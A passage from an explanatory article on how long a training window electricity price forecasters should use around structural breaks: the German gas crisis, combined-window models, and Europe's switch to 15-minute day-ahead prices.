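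However, the full method keeps more than 80% of the 13 months on average, and de Marcos and colleagues do not test all 13 months without selection. Some of the improvement may come from using more data.

Selection also requires a comparable earlier period. In 2017 there had been earlier cold spells and windless weeks, but at the start of the energy crisis there was nothing similar in the previous 13 months. Forecasters therefore have reason to archive the 2022 data even after removing them from the estimation window, because those data could be the most useful available if gas prices surge again.

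#### Combining several lengths

A forecaster can also combine models trained on different amounts of past data. *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023) describes models retrained every day from October 2022 to April 2023, as the gas crisis eased. One of them combines four versions with different training lengths, using weights that depend on past forecasts. Those forecasts need earlier data of their own, so the complete system required data from mid-2021 for its first forecast. Adding a weighting step can therefore bring back old data that a short window would exclude.

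### One crisis with many causes

The German crisis lasted 502 days, which gives each model about 12,000 hourly errors, but they all come from a single rise and fall in prices. A method that suited this crisis could do badly in the next one. The two German studies aren't independent evidence either, since they share an author and cover mostly the same days.

Other things changed at the same time. *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons with econometric electricity price forecasting* mentions the recovery from the pandemic and Europe's climate policies, and Ben Amor and Ziel point to government intervention and the growth of renewable energy. Their best model's RMSE rose from 19.4 in 2023 to 26.2 in 2024 while its MAE stayed at about 13, so the increase came from a small number of very large misses. Outdated crisis data can't easily explain this increase, because the crisis was further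 in the past by 2024.

To isolate the effect of window length, researchers would have to repeat the forecasts for the crisis period with the same model and settings, changing only the length. El Mahtout and Ziel's two tests do not isolate this effect because they change the tuning period along with the window.

Knowing the dates of the crisis is another advantage of hindsight. In September 2021, nobody knew whether high gas prices would last for weeks or years. The French lockdown had an official starting date, so we can learn little from its results about how well a reset would work when the forecaster has to guess the date of the break.

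### The move to 15-minute prices

Some breaks are known well in advance. Europe's shared day-ahead auction switched from hourly to 15-minute prices for deliveries from 1 October 2025 (*Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, 2026), so a normal day now has 96 prices instead of 24. It is still unclear how much this affected forecast accuracy.

The lack of history may be a greater difficulty with higher-frequency prices than computing time, which is what Ben Amor and Ziel mainly discuss. A 364-day window of real 15-minute prices was not possible until the end of September 2026, and a 728-day window won't be possible until late September 2027. Having four times as many prices per day does not make up for this, because the prices still cover only one winter.

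Australia had a comparable change in October 2021, when five-minute settlement replaced 30-minute settlement. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) trains its models only on data from that month onward. This avoids mixing data from two sets of rules and is easy once several years of data have accumulated, but in the first months it would have left very little data.

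In Europe, a forecaster could keep using the old hourly prices to estimate each hour's average price, and use the new 15-minute prices only to estimate the pattern within the hour. Suppose the four prices between 6 and 7 p.m. are €60, €80, €100 and €120 as solar output fades. The average of €90 depends on demand, wind and fuel costs, and the forecaster has years of hourly data for estimating their effects. Estimating the differences from that average (−€30, −€10, +€10 and +€30) requires 15-minute prices.

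The forecaster would then have a long window for the level and a short one for the pattern. German data on demand and renewable output were already available at 15-minute intervals before the change, which helps to estimate the pattern. But the average of four 15-minute prices may differ from the price that an hourly auction would have set, so even the long window could contain a small break on 1 October 2025.
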